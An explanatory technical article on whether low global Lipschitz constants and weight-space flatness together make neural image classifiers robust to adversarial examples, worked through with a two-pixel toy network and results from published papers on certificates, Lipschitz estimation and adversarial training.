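# Low global Lipschitz constants and flatness as joint requirements for robust neural classifiers

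## What do robustness, Lipschitz constants and flatness mean for a classifier?

A neural classifier is a mathematical function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Classifiers can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail when someone deliberately changes an input slightly, often by less than the eye can notice. Robustness is the ability to withstand such changes. Researchers have looked for properties that would make a network robust. One candidate is a low Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Another is flatness, which usually means that the network's error barely changes when the weights change a little. It isn't obvious that flatness in this sense has anything to do with altered inputs.

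### A two-pixel classifier

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) describes a deep network as a chain of affine maps (multiply by a matrix of weights, then add a constant) with a simple nonlinear function between them. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

A network small enough to work through by hand has an input of two pixels, x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Its task is to decide which pixel is brighter. It first computes two features:

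φ₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and φ₂ = max(0, 3(x₂ − x₁))

The network then multiplies each feature by 5 to get two scores, called logits, one for "left" and one for "right". It predicts the class with the highest logit, and the margin is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. Everything before the last linear layer is the feature extractor, φ. The weights of the last layer are w, here the two fives. The factor 3 makes the network steeper on one side than on the other.

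Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a set of labelled examples.

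For the image (0.6, 0.4), whose correct label is "left", the features are (0.2, 0) and the logits are (1, 0). The margin is 1, the probability of "left" is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. AlexNet, a well-known image network from 2012, classified some photographs correctly but labelled them "ostrich" after changes that were hard to see. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but left 51% correctly classified, while adversarial changes of about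 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Two measures of the size of a change are common. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files usually store each of these values as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks typically receive them divided by 255. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets every value rise or fall by at most 8 on the original scale.

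*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, at the standard perturbation limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

Most attacks rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. At (0.6, 0.4) the gradient is (−1.34, 1.34), so darkening the left pixel and brightening the right one raise the loss equally fast. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full permitted size, up or down in each pixel according to the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step leaves the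 permitted region, PGD projects the input back to the nearest permitted point. A typical setting is ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. On the two-pixel image, four steps reach the limit and the projection undoes the other six. In a deep network the gradient can change direction between steps, so the later steps are worth the extra computation.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how well PGD finds the worst case. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not exclude rare points with a much higher loss.

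The same authors turned the attack into a defence called adversarial training. For each training example, PGD searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this procedure comes with no guarantee, because PGD only approximates the worst case.

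### Two meanings of "robust"

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of robustness in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. Prediction robustness at an input means that no change of size δ or less alters the predicted class. Loss robustness means that no such change raises the loss by more than a tolerance ε. The two-pixel network shows how one can hold without the other. In each altered row of the table, the left pixel is dimmer and the right pixel is brighter by the same amount.

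| Change to each pixel | Input | Logits | Probability of "left" | Loss | Predicted class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (0.600, 0.400) | (1.00, 0) | 0.73 | 0.31 | left |
| 8/255 | (0.569, 0.431) | (0.69, 0) | 0.67 | 0.41 | left |
| 0.11 | (0.490, 0.510) | (0, 0.30) | 0.43 | 0.85 | right |

A change of 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.09 but does not flip the label. At that size the network is prediction robust at this input, but with a tolerance of 0.05 it is not loss robust. A network can also be loss robust without being prediction robust. Here, a change of 0.11 flips the label but raises the loss by only 0.54, which is within a tolerance of 0.6.

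A loss guarantee therefore ensures a correct label only if its tolerance is small enough. As long as the loss stays below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the classifier predicts it. Walter and colleagues note that a rise in loss of more than ln k, where k is the number of classes, guarantees a flip, because the correct class then has a probability below 1/k. With ten classes, ln k is about 2.30, and a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 is compatible with either a correct or an incorrect label. The loss version is still useful because the loss varies smoothly, whereas the label jumps. An argument from flatness has to use the loss, because curvature is a property of the loss.

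### Tested and certified robustness

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. Many comparisons use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel lists 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models for the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The most robust of them reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack and has a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) of 93.6%. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against a different set of attacks.

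A certificate gives an input a certified radius, a distance within which the predicted class provably cannot change. For example, the image (0.6, 0.4) lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.141 from the line x₁ = x₂, where the label flips. A certified radius of 0.03 would be valid but cautious for this image, while a radius of 0.2 would be false because the label changes within that distance. Certified robust accuracy at a given perturbation size is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least that size. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

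Both conditions matter, because a certificate shows that a prediction is stable but does not show whether it is correct. Brau and colleagues observe that if the network is confidently wrong at some input, a certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. They also distinguish robustness from the ability to prove it. A network may be very hard to fool even though no practical method can certify it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify but may still be robust only within tiny radii.

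### Global and local Lipschitz constants

The global Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. A local Lipschitz constant is the same ratio restricted to inputs near a given point. The map from inputs to predicted labels cannot have a finite L because the label jumps at the decision boundary, so the constant refers to the classifier's logits or features.

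For the two-pixel feature extractor, with ℓ2 distances throughout, the ratio is at most √2, about 1.41, wherever the left pixel is brighter. Where the right pixel is brighter, the factor 3 raises this bound to 4.24. The local constant around (0.6, 0.4) is therefore 1.41, and the global constant is 4.24. The last layer multiplies the extractor's output by 5, so the whole network has a global constant of 21.2. A global constant covers every possible input, so one steep region is enough to raise it, even if that region contains no realistic image.

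Computing L exactly is NP-hard, which Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) name as a practical limit on their theory in *The Uncanny Valley*. The usual substitute is an upper bound built from the layers, and *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives the layer constants needed to compute it. Under ℓ2, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Under ℓ∞, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix. ReLU has a constant of 1. The bound is the product of the constants of successive layers, which for the two-pixel network under ℓ2 is 4.47 × 5 = 22.4, slightly above the true 21.2. The overestimate is typically much larger in deep networks.

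This explanation of adversarial examples goes back to the paper that named them. Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds for the eight weight layers of AlexNet and found values between 2.75 and 11. Their product is roughly 790,000, which would allow a tiny change in the input to grow greatly on its way through the network. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, and noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist. How small the bound must be depends on the margin, since a certified radius is the margin divided by a multiple of L.

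### Flat in what?

The gradient of the loss gives its slope. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. A flat loss has low curvature. The trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries, is a common summary of the total curvature.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced flat minima to the field in 1994, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays similarly small. Many weights at a flat minimum can be specified with low precision, whereas a sharp minimum requires high precision. A flat minimum therefore takes fewer bits to describe, which they argued makes the network simpler and less prone to overfitting, or fitting chance features of the training data. In one test they trained networks on 200 noisy points, and their method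 had a lower test error than ordinary training in all ten comparisons. They wanted to improve generalization, meaning accuracy on new data from the same source, and their experiments did not include deliberately altered inputs.

Since then, writers have used "flat" to describe the loss as a function of at least three things. Flatness in the weights is the original sense, and the one writers usually mean when they don't specify. Flatness in the features means that the loss curves little when φ(x) changes and w stays fixed. Flatness in the input means that the loss curves little when the pixels change, which is directly connected to adversarial examples because an attacker changes the pixels.

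The three curvatures can differ greatly at the same point of the same network. At (0.6, 0.4), the second derivative of the loss is about 0.008 in the weight that multiplies φ₁, about 4.9 in φ₁ itself, and about 9.8 along the steepest direction in the input. The units differ, so these values don't show that the network is six hundred times flatter in its weights than in its features. For this reason, Walter and colleagues use relative sharpness, which multiplies the trace of the Hessian in the last layer's weights by the squared norm of those weights. Low values mean a flat loss. Flatness of one kind also does not guarantee flatness of the others. Walter and colleagues cite Kanai and colleagues (2023), who concluded that smoothness in the input leads to a loss that is not flat in the weights.

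### The claim that both are needed

In the 2024 paper, Walter and colleagues argued that flatness alone cannot account for adversarial robustness, because it describes the loss around the examples where it is measured, not the network's behavior further away. They therefore combined flatness with a low global Lipschitz constant. They consider the flatness of the loss in the last layer's weights, at the clean examples, and the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, not of the whole network. If the loss is flat and the Lipschitz constant is small, their theorem limits how much a small change to the input can raise the loss, a property called loss robustness. In the abstract, they describe a "need" for the combination, which is a stronger claim than the theorem's, that the combination is enough. The conference version, *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2026),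 instead states that "flatness implies local but not global adversarial robustness."

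## What does a small global Lipschitz constant guarantee?

If a classifier's global Lipschitz constant L is known, its logits for an image are enough to calculate a distance within which the predicted class cannot change. L bounds the change in the whole network's logits relative to the change in the pixels, with both measured in ℓ2. A small L helps only if the margin between the top two logits is not proportionally small, and L is hard to compute for an ordinary trained network.

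### The margin certificate

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved that if a network predicts class y for an image, a change to the image of ℓ2 size d cannot alter the prediction when d is smaller than margin / (√2 L). Here L is the network's global Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, and the margin is the network's score for y minus its highest score for any other class.

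1. By the definition of L, the vector of logits moves by at most L·d.
2. Take any rival class j. Let a be the amount by which the logit of y falls and b the amount by which the logit of j rises. The gap between the two shrinks by a + b.
3. These are two entries of the total change in the logits, so a² + b² is at most L²d².
4. Since (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)², the sum a + b is at most √2 L·d.
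5. The gap was at least as large as the margin to begin with, so it stays above zero as long as √2 L·d is smaller than the margin. This holds for every rival, so y keeps the highest logit.

With logits of 2.1 and 1.4 and L = 1, the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.7/√2, about 0.495. In the worst case, the first logit falls by 0.35 and the second rises by 0.35, so they meet at 1.75. This image passes at the common test radius of 108/255, about 0.424, because its certified radius is larger. With L = 1, any margin above about 0.6 would pass.

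Brau and colleagues give the formula for other norms. Under ℓ∞, with L measured in the same norm, the divisor is 2L instead of √2 L because both logits can then change by the full L·d.

A certified radius can be much smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. The two-pixel network has a margin of 1 at (0.6, 0.4) and a global constant of 21.2, which gives a radius of 0.033, but the label doesn't change until a distance of 0.141. A factor of 3 in this gap comes from the steep region where the right pixel is brighter, which lies beyond the boundary. The remaining factor of √2 arises because the bound allows both logits to change when only one does.

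Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that treats the last layer separately. For each rival class, it divides the gap between the predicted class's logit and the rival's by the product of the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant and the distance between the two classes' last-layer weight vectors. The smallest result is the certified radius. This radius is never smaller than the one obtained by multiplying the extractor's constant by the last layer's spectral norm, and it is larger when the weight vectors are similar.

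### Only the ratio of margin to L matters

Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the decision and the radius stay the same. The probabilities change, however. With two classes, logits of 2.1 and 1.4 give the first class a probability of 0.67, while logits of 21 and 14 give it 0.999. If that class is correct, the loss falls from 0.40 to about 0.001. Training can therefore lower the loss by scaling up the logits, without making the network more robust.

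Brau and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer image network, had a margin of 10.2 on it, but the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, built so that L is at most 1, had a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, but this gave it a certified radius of about 0.24.

The scale of the features is just as arbitrary. Dividing every feature by ten and multiplying w by ten cuts the extractor's Lipschitz constant to a tenth but leaves every logit unchanged. A low constant for the extractor is therefore informative only if the size of w is also known.

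A small global Lipschitz constant L guarantees nothing useful by itself. For example, a network that outputs the logits (1, 0) for every image has L = 0. No change to an image can flip its prediction, but the network can't distinguish between classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions become the best solution if training requires an extremely large certified radius. Useful certificates require large margins on correctly classified images, which depend on how the network is trained.

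The radius does not depend on the true label, so it is still 0.495 if the logit of 2.1 belongs to the wrong class.

### Why L is hard to know for a trained network

Feed-forward networks made of standard layers have a finite L unless they use attention, the core mechanism of transformer models. But ordinary training does not compute L.

In a ReLU network, each ReLU is on or off depending on the sign of its input. For a fixed on/off pattern, the network is a single affine map whose Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its matrix. L is the largest such norm over all the patterns that some input can produce. Even a network with 100 ReLUs can have up to about 10³⁰ patterns.

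Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding a network's Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard, even for two linear layers with ReLUs between them. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can find L for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. Their proof starts from the NP-hard problem of maximizing a convex quadratic function whose variables each lie between 0 and 1. They turn any such problem into a network in which each variable is the slope of one ReLU. The maximum equals L², so a fast method for finding L would also solve the original problem.

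The product of the layers' spectral norms is easy to compute but can be a very loose upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For example, if two consecutive linear layers have matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100. But together the layers leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For the image with logits of 2.1 and 1.4, using 100 instead of 1 would shrink the certified radius from 0.495 to 0.005.

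The product is exact only if each layer's most stretched direction lines up with the next layer's. Scaman and Virmaux expect these directions to be misaligned in practice. In an idealized case, where each layer mainly stretches one random direction, they calculated that every ReLU layer makes the product too large by a factor of about π. With five linear layers and four ReLU layers between them, the product is roughly 100 times too large.

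They also trained small networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With only two inputs, a grid search comes close to the true L. The table compares the grid search estimate with the product and with SeqLip, their own upper bound, which handles consecutive layers in pairs to account for some of the misalignment.

| Number of layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
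| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

When depth increased from four layers to ten, the grid-search value less than tripled, while the product grew almost 600-fold. For AlexNet, the product was about 36 million, and an approximate version of SeqLip gave 5.5 million. Scaman and Virmaux did not determine how far these values are from the true constant.

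Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much such loose bounds weaken certificates. For a small image network with ordinary training, they estimated that their layer-by-layer bound was 39.9 times the true global constant. That ratio may be somewhat too high, because they could only estimate the true constant from the largest gradients they found. Replacing the global constant with a local one would have gained only another factor of 1.13. The median certified radius was 0.012, whereas the DeepFool attack found adversarial changes with a median size of 0.97. Most of that gap came from the poor estimate of L.

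Software can introduce the opposite error. Programs often compute a spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles on the most stretched direction. Brau and colleagues point out that this approaches the norm from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes the certified radius too large. They also describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the code of one published certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

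### Tighter estimates and their cost

The product of layer norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant of even a simple function like |x|. The constant is 1, and a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The product of the two layer norms is 2, because it is calculated as if both ReLUs could be active at once. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* proves that, under ℓ∞, no ReLU network that computes |x| can have a product below 2, so a tighter result needs a different kind of bound.

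*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduces LipSDP, a method for computing an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. The product bound uses only the fact that a ReLU never enlarges a change in its input, while LipSDP also uses the fact that a ReLU never reverses the change. If the input of a ReLU changes by u, its output therefore changes by some v between 0 and u, or equivalently, v(u − v) ≥ 0. LipSDP gives each ReLU's inequality a non-negative weight and looks for the weights that prove the smallest bound on the whole network.

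For |x|, equal weights are enough. Suppose x changes by d, ReLU(x) by a and ReLU(−x) by b. The two inequalities are a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(−d − b) ≥ 0, and adding them gives a² + b² ≤ (a − b)d. The output changes by a + b, and the identity from the margin proof gives:

(a + b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)² ≤ 2(a − b)d − (a − b)² = d² − (a − b − d)² ≤ d²

The output never changes by more than the input, so LipSDP finds the exact constant, 1.

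In a larger network, finding the best weights is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem with a constraint on the eigenvalues of a matrix. Solvers can find the global optimum, but the matrix grows with the network, and deep or wide networks soon require too much computation. On networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Fazlyab and colleagues reported bounds that almost matched the true constant. Their tightest version, which also used inequalities linking pairs of neurons, was impractical for large networks and later turned out to be invalid in general. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) cites counterexamples to that version and avoids the problem by using only one weight per neuron.

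Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, describe LipSDP with one weight per neuron as the tightest available bound with a polynomial-time guarantee. They show that one choice of LipSDP's weights gives the product bound, so LipSDP is never looser than the product bound. ECLipsE-Fast, which takes less computation, sets the weights layer by layer with a formula and needs no solver. For the |x| network it gives √2, which lies between the product bound of 2 and the exact value of 1. Syed and Hu add an adjustable factor between 0 and 2 to each layer's formula. As that factor approaches 2, the bound for |x| approaches 1.

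Other methods try to reduce the computation LipSDP needs. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) exploits the many zeros in LipSDP's matrix and gets the same estimates. ECLipsE, which uses a solver, unlike ECLipsE-Fast, works through the network one layer at a time, and its memory use does not grow with depth, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) bounds the local constant instead, and this bound approaches the network's exact local slope as the input region shrinks. Even so, Syed and Hu judge LipSDP-based methods much less scalable than the product bound.

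A more precise estimate of L can't make a fragile network robust. ResNet-56's label for that image flips at a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate for the image can exceed 0.07. Many researchers avoid the estimation problem by building networks with a known, small L.

### Other ways to guarantee robustness

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, whatever its Lipschitz constant L. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and predicts the class that the classifier chooses most often. If the top class has probability p₁ under this noise and the runner-up has probability p₂, the certified ℓ2 radius is (σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)), where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

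Brau and colleagues explain that randomized smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate. Applying Ψ⁻¹ to a smoothed probability gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, even if the original network is very steep. But the probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and each prediction takes many passes through the network, whereas the margin certificate takes one. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

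Formal verification checks an existing network at one input and one radius. It expresses the network and the permitted changes as constraints and passes them to a solver. Because it examines only the region around the input, it can certify a network's predictions even when its global L is very large. For ReLU networks, however, complete verification is NP-complete. Faster verifiers solve a simplified problem and sometimes cannot reach an answer.

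The choice of norm can decide which method looks stronger. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a network for large margins and obtained a median certified ℓ2 radius of 1.02. On images of 28 × 28 pixels, this guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.036. Kolter and Wong used the same architecture with a solver-based method designed for ℓ∞. They certified more than 94% of examples against ℓ∞ changes of 0.1, but their method needed much more computation.

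A Lipschitz bound can provide the certificate that adversarial training alone does not. Fazlyab and colleagues found that two robust training procedures greatly reduced the LipSDP bounds of MNIST networks, and they used these smaller bounds to certify a minimum size for any adversarial change to the test images.

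## How could flatness in the weights protect against changes to the input?

An attacker changes only the pixels, whereas flatness describes how the loss responds when only the weights change. The two are connected because a network multiplies weights by inputs. A change to either factor can change the product in the same way, and the loss depends only on the product.

### An input change as a weight change

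Walter and colleagues begin with a linear model, where the weight matrix w multiplies the input x directly. If every pixel value grows by the same small fraction δ, then

w(x + δx) = wx + δwx = (w + δw)x

The logits are the same as if the input had stayed fixed and every weight had grown by the fraction δ. If the loss is flat in w, this weight change barely affects it, so the input change barely affects it either.

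Attackers rarely brighten all pixels in proportion, but the identity extends to other changes. For any input change d, some weight change E satisfies Ex = wd, so w(x + d) = (w + E)x. The smallest such E is no larger relative to w than d is relative to x, so an input change of 10% can be matched by a weight change of at most 10%.

The last layer of the two-pixel network shows this, because it is linear in the features. Its weight matrix w has fives on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the image (0.6, 0.4) gives the features (0.2, 0). If the second feature rises from 0 to 0.02, the logit for "right" rises from 0 to 0.1. The logits change in the same way if the features stay at (0.2, 0) and the weight linking the first feature to "right" rises from 0 to 0.5.

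The matching weight change depends on the image, so the loss has to be flat at each image. The average loss over a training set can be flat even if the loss on a few images is sharp. The attacker also chooses the direction of the change, so the loss has to be flat in the worst direction. For the last layer, the trace of the Hessian is at least as large as the curvature in any single direction, because cross-entropy never curves downwards in that layer's weights.

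### What depth changes

In a deep network, w multiplies the features φ(x) instead of the pixels. The identity still holds for a change in the features, but a small relative change in the pixels can become a large relative change in the features. On the two-pixel image, changing each pixel by 8/255 moves the input by 6% of its length and the features by 31% of theirs. Changing each pixel by 0.11, which flips the label, moves the input by 22% and the features by 104%. The matching weight change is then about as large as w, and curvature at a single point is a poor guide to the effect of a change that large. A Lipschitz bound on φ would limit this amplification.

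The first layer does multiply the pixels directly, so there the identity is exact however deep the network is. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this to link flat minima to small input gradients. They consider a network with a single output f and first-layer weights W₁. If g is the gradient of f with respect to the product W₁x, the chain rule gives gxᵀ as the gradient in W₁ and W₁ᵀg as the gradient in x. Both contain g, and it follows that

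‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖gradient of f in W₁‖

The link to flatness also assumes that the loss is the squared error and that the network fits every training label exactly. The trace of the Hessian then equals the average squared gradient of f with respect to the weights. So if the trace is small, the input gradients at the training points are also small on average, as long as ‖W₁‖ is not too large and no input is close to zero.

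Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using various learning rates and batch sizes. Networks with small weight gradients also had small input gradients, and high learning rates and small batches tended to produce both. The experiments didn't measure accuracy under attack. Another theorem limits how much the output can change close to a training point, if the weight gradients don't grow too much nearby, but it doesn't bound the global Lipschitz constant.

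The argument doesn't carry over directly to cross-entropy. With squared error and a perfect fit, the trace can be small only if the gradients are small, but with cross-entropy it also shrinks when the classifier becomes more confident.

### Why raw curvature misleads

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues showed that the Hessian can change a great deal while the network's function stays the same. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, describe the argument for a two-layer ReLU network. Multiplying the first layer by a positive number α and dividing the second by α leaves every output unchanged, because ReLU scales its output by the same positive factor as its input. But the curvature in the second layer's weights is multiplied by α².

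In the two-pixel network, multiplying both features by ten and dividing w by ten raises the trace of the last-layer Hessian at (0.6, 0.4) from 0.016 to 1.6. The logits don't change, so the network is as robust as before, and the trace cannot by itself explain robustness.

Stutz and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, which measures the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, was 1,990. Doubling the weights of the convolutional layers reduced it to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936. Neither change affected robustness, because a normalization step after each of these layers cancels the scaling.

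The bound of Ma and Ying has a similar weakness, since rescaling can make ‖W₁‖ arbitrarily large. They reply that ordinary training doesn't produce such lopsided networks, because gradient descent roughly preserves the balance between neighbouring layers. In their FashionMNIST network, ‖W₁‖ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 training steps and was only 2.27 after 50,000.

Relative sharpness (κ) corrects for rescaling by multiplying the trace by the squared norm of w. In the rescaled two-pixel network, the trace is a hundred times larger and ‖w‖² is a hundred times smaller, so κ stays at 0.79. Petzka and colleagues introduced the underlying measure, relative flatness, in 2021.

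Walter and colleagues use a simplified version of the measure, and they note that it can change when individual neurons are rescaled. If we multiply only the first feature of the two-pixel network by ten and divide its weight by ten, the network still computes the same function, but κ at (0.6, 0.4) rises from 0.79 to about 40. A high κ can therefore be an artefact of scaling. A low κ is more informative, because the simplified measure is an upper bound on the full one, a result Walter and colleagues take from Han and colleagues (2025).

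### The closed form of relative sharpness

For cross-entropy, κ at a single input has a simple formula. Let pⱼ be the probability the network assigns to class j, and zⱼ be that class's logit.

1. The derivative of the loss with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ − yⱼ, where yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
2. Differentiating again with respect to zⱼ gives pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). The label has dropped out, because yⱼ is a constant.
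3. The weight that links feature i to class j affects zⱼ at the rate φᵢ, so the second derivative in that weight is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)φᵢ².
4. The trace is the sum of these values over all classes and features, which is Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖².
5. Multiplying by the squared norm of the weights gives κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖².

The formula also makes κ easy to compute. With ten classes and 512 features, the Hessian has about 26 million entries, but the formula uses only the probabilities, the features and the norm of w.

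The three factors are the size of the weights, the network's uncertainty and the size of the features. The uncertainty term is 0 when one class has all the probability, and with ten classes it reaches its maximum of 0.9 when they are all equally likely. The features can be scaled up and the weights scaled down to compensate, or the reverse, so only the product of their sizes matters.

That product and the uncertainty term are related because larger weights produce larger logits, which usually make the network more confident. In the table, w grows in the two-pixel network while the feature extractor stays fixed.

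| w multiplied by | Logits at (0.6, 0.4) | Probability of "left" | κ | ℓ2 distance to the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.141 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 1.68 | 0.141 |
| 4 | (4, 0) | 0.98 | 1.13 | 0.141 |
| 10 | (10, 0) | 0.99995 | 0.018 | 0.141 |

At first κ rises because ‖w‖² grows faster than the uncertainty shrinks. Once the network is confident, the uncertainty shrinks roughly exponentially and κ falls sharply. The distance to the decision boundary doesn't change. The true label isn't in the formula, so κ would be just as small if "left" were the wrong answer.

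### Curvature in earlier layers

κ measures only the last layer. Walter and colleagues justify this by arguing that the earlier layers of a ReLU network inherit all their curvature from the last one.

Suppose a layer takes inputs a and computes ReLU(Wa), and let H be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The Hessian with respect to its inputs is WᵀDHDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. For a general layer, the chain rule adds a term that contains the layer's own curvature, but this term is zero here because a ReLU is linear on both sides of zero. Applying this formula to each layer in turn gives the curvature in the pixels. The curvature in a layer's weights also contains DHD as a factor, so if the loss has no curvature in the logits, it has none in the inputs or weights of any earlier layer.

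Walter and colleagues also claim that any sharpness measure based on the Hessian is highest in the last layer. The recursion doesn't imply this, because W can amplify curvature as it propagates to earlier layers, and the two-pixel network is a counterexample. At (0.6, 0.4), the second derivative of the loss is 0.008 in the last-layer weight on φ₁ but 1.77 in the first-layer weight on the left pixel. The first layer's value is still higher after multiplying each layer's trace by its squared norm, as κ does, at about 51 compared with 0.79 for the last layer. Near-zero curvature does propagate to earlier layers in a ReLU network, but only if the layers don't amplify it too much.

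The recursion also holds only until an input change switches a ReLU on or off. The slope can then jump, and the Hessian at the original input does not capture that jump. In the two-pixel network, this happens at x₁ = x₂, where the steeper side begins.

Walter and colleagues say in a footnote that the result fails for transformers, because attention can introduce curvature of its own. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so the second term in the chain rule doesn't vanish. A flat last layer in a transformer is therefore weaker evidence about earlier layers.

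### Flatness in adversarially trained networks

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) investigated why adversarial training works much better on training images than on new ones. After 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, their network withstood attacks on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. They plotted the loss on attacked images against random changes to the weights, and found that the curve became sharper as this gap grew.

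Their remedy, adversarial weight perturbation, attacks the weights as well as the images. Each training step has three parts:

1. PGD finds an altered version of each image in the batch.
2. A gradient step finds a weight change that raises the loss on these altered images. The change to each layer is limited to a small fraction of that layer's norm, such as 0.5%, so rescaling a layer also rescales its limit.
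3. Training computes the gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the original weights.

This added about 8% to the training time. On a ResNet-18 at the standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, it raised the best accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 52.79% to 55.39%. Wu and colleagues also added it to five existing training methods on larger networks, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points. The highest result, 60.05%, is now well below the 75.28% at the top of Bunzel's 2026 list. Random weight changes were not an effective substitute, because they flattened the loss only when they were so large that the network trained badly.

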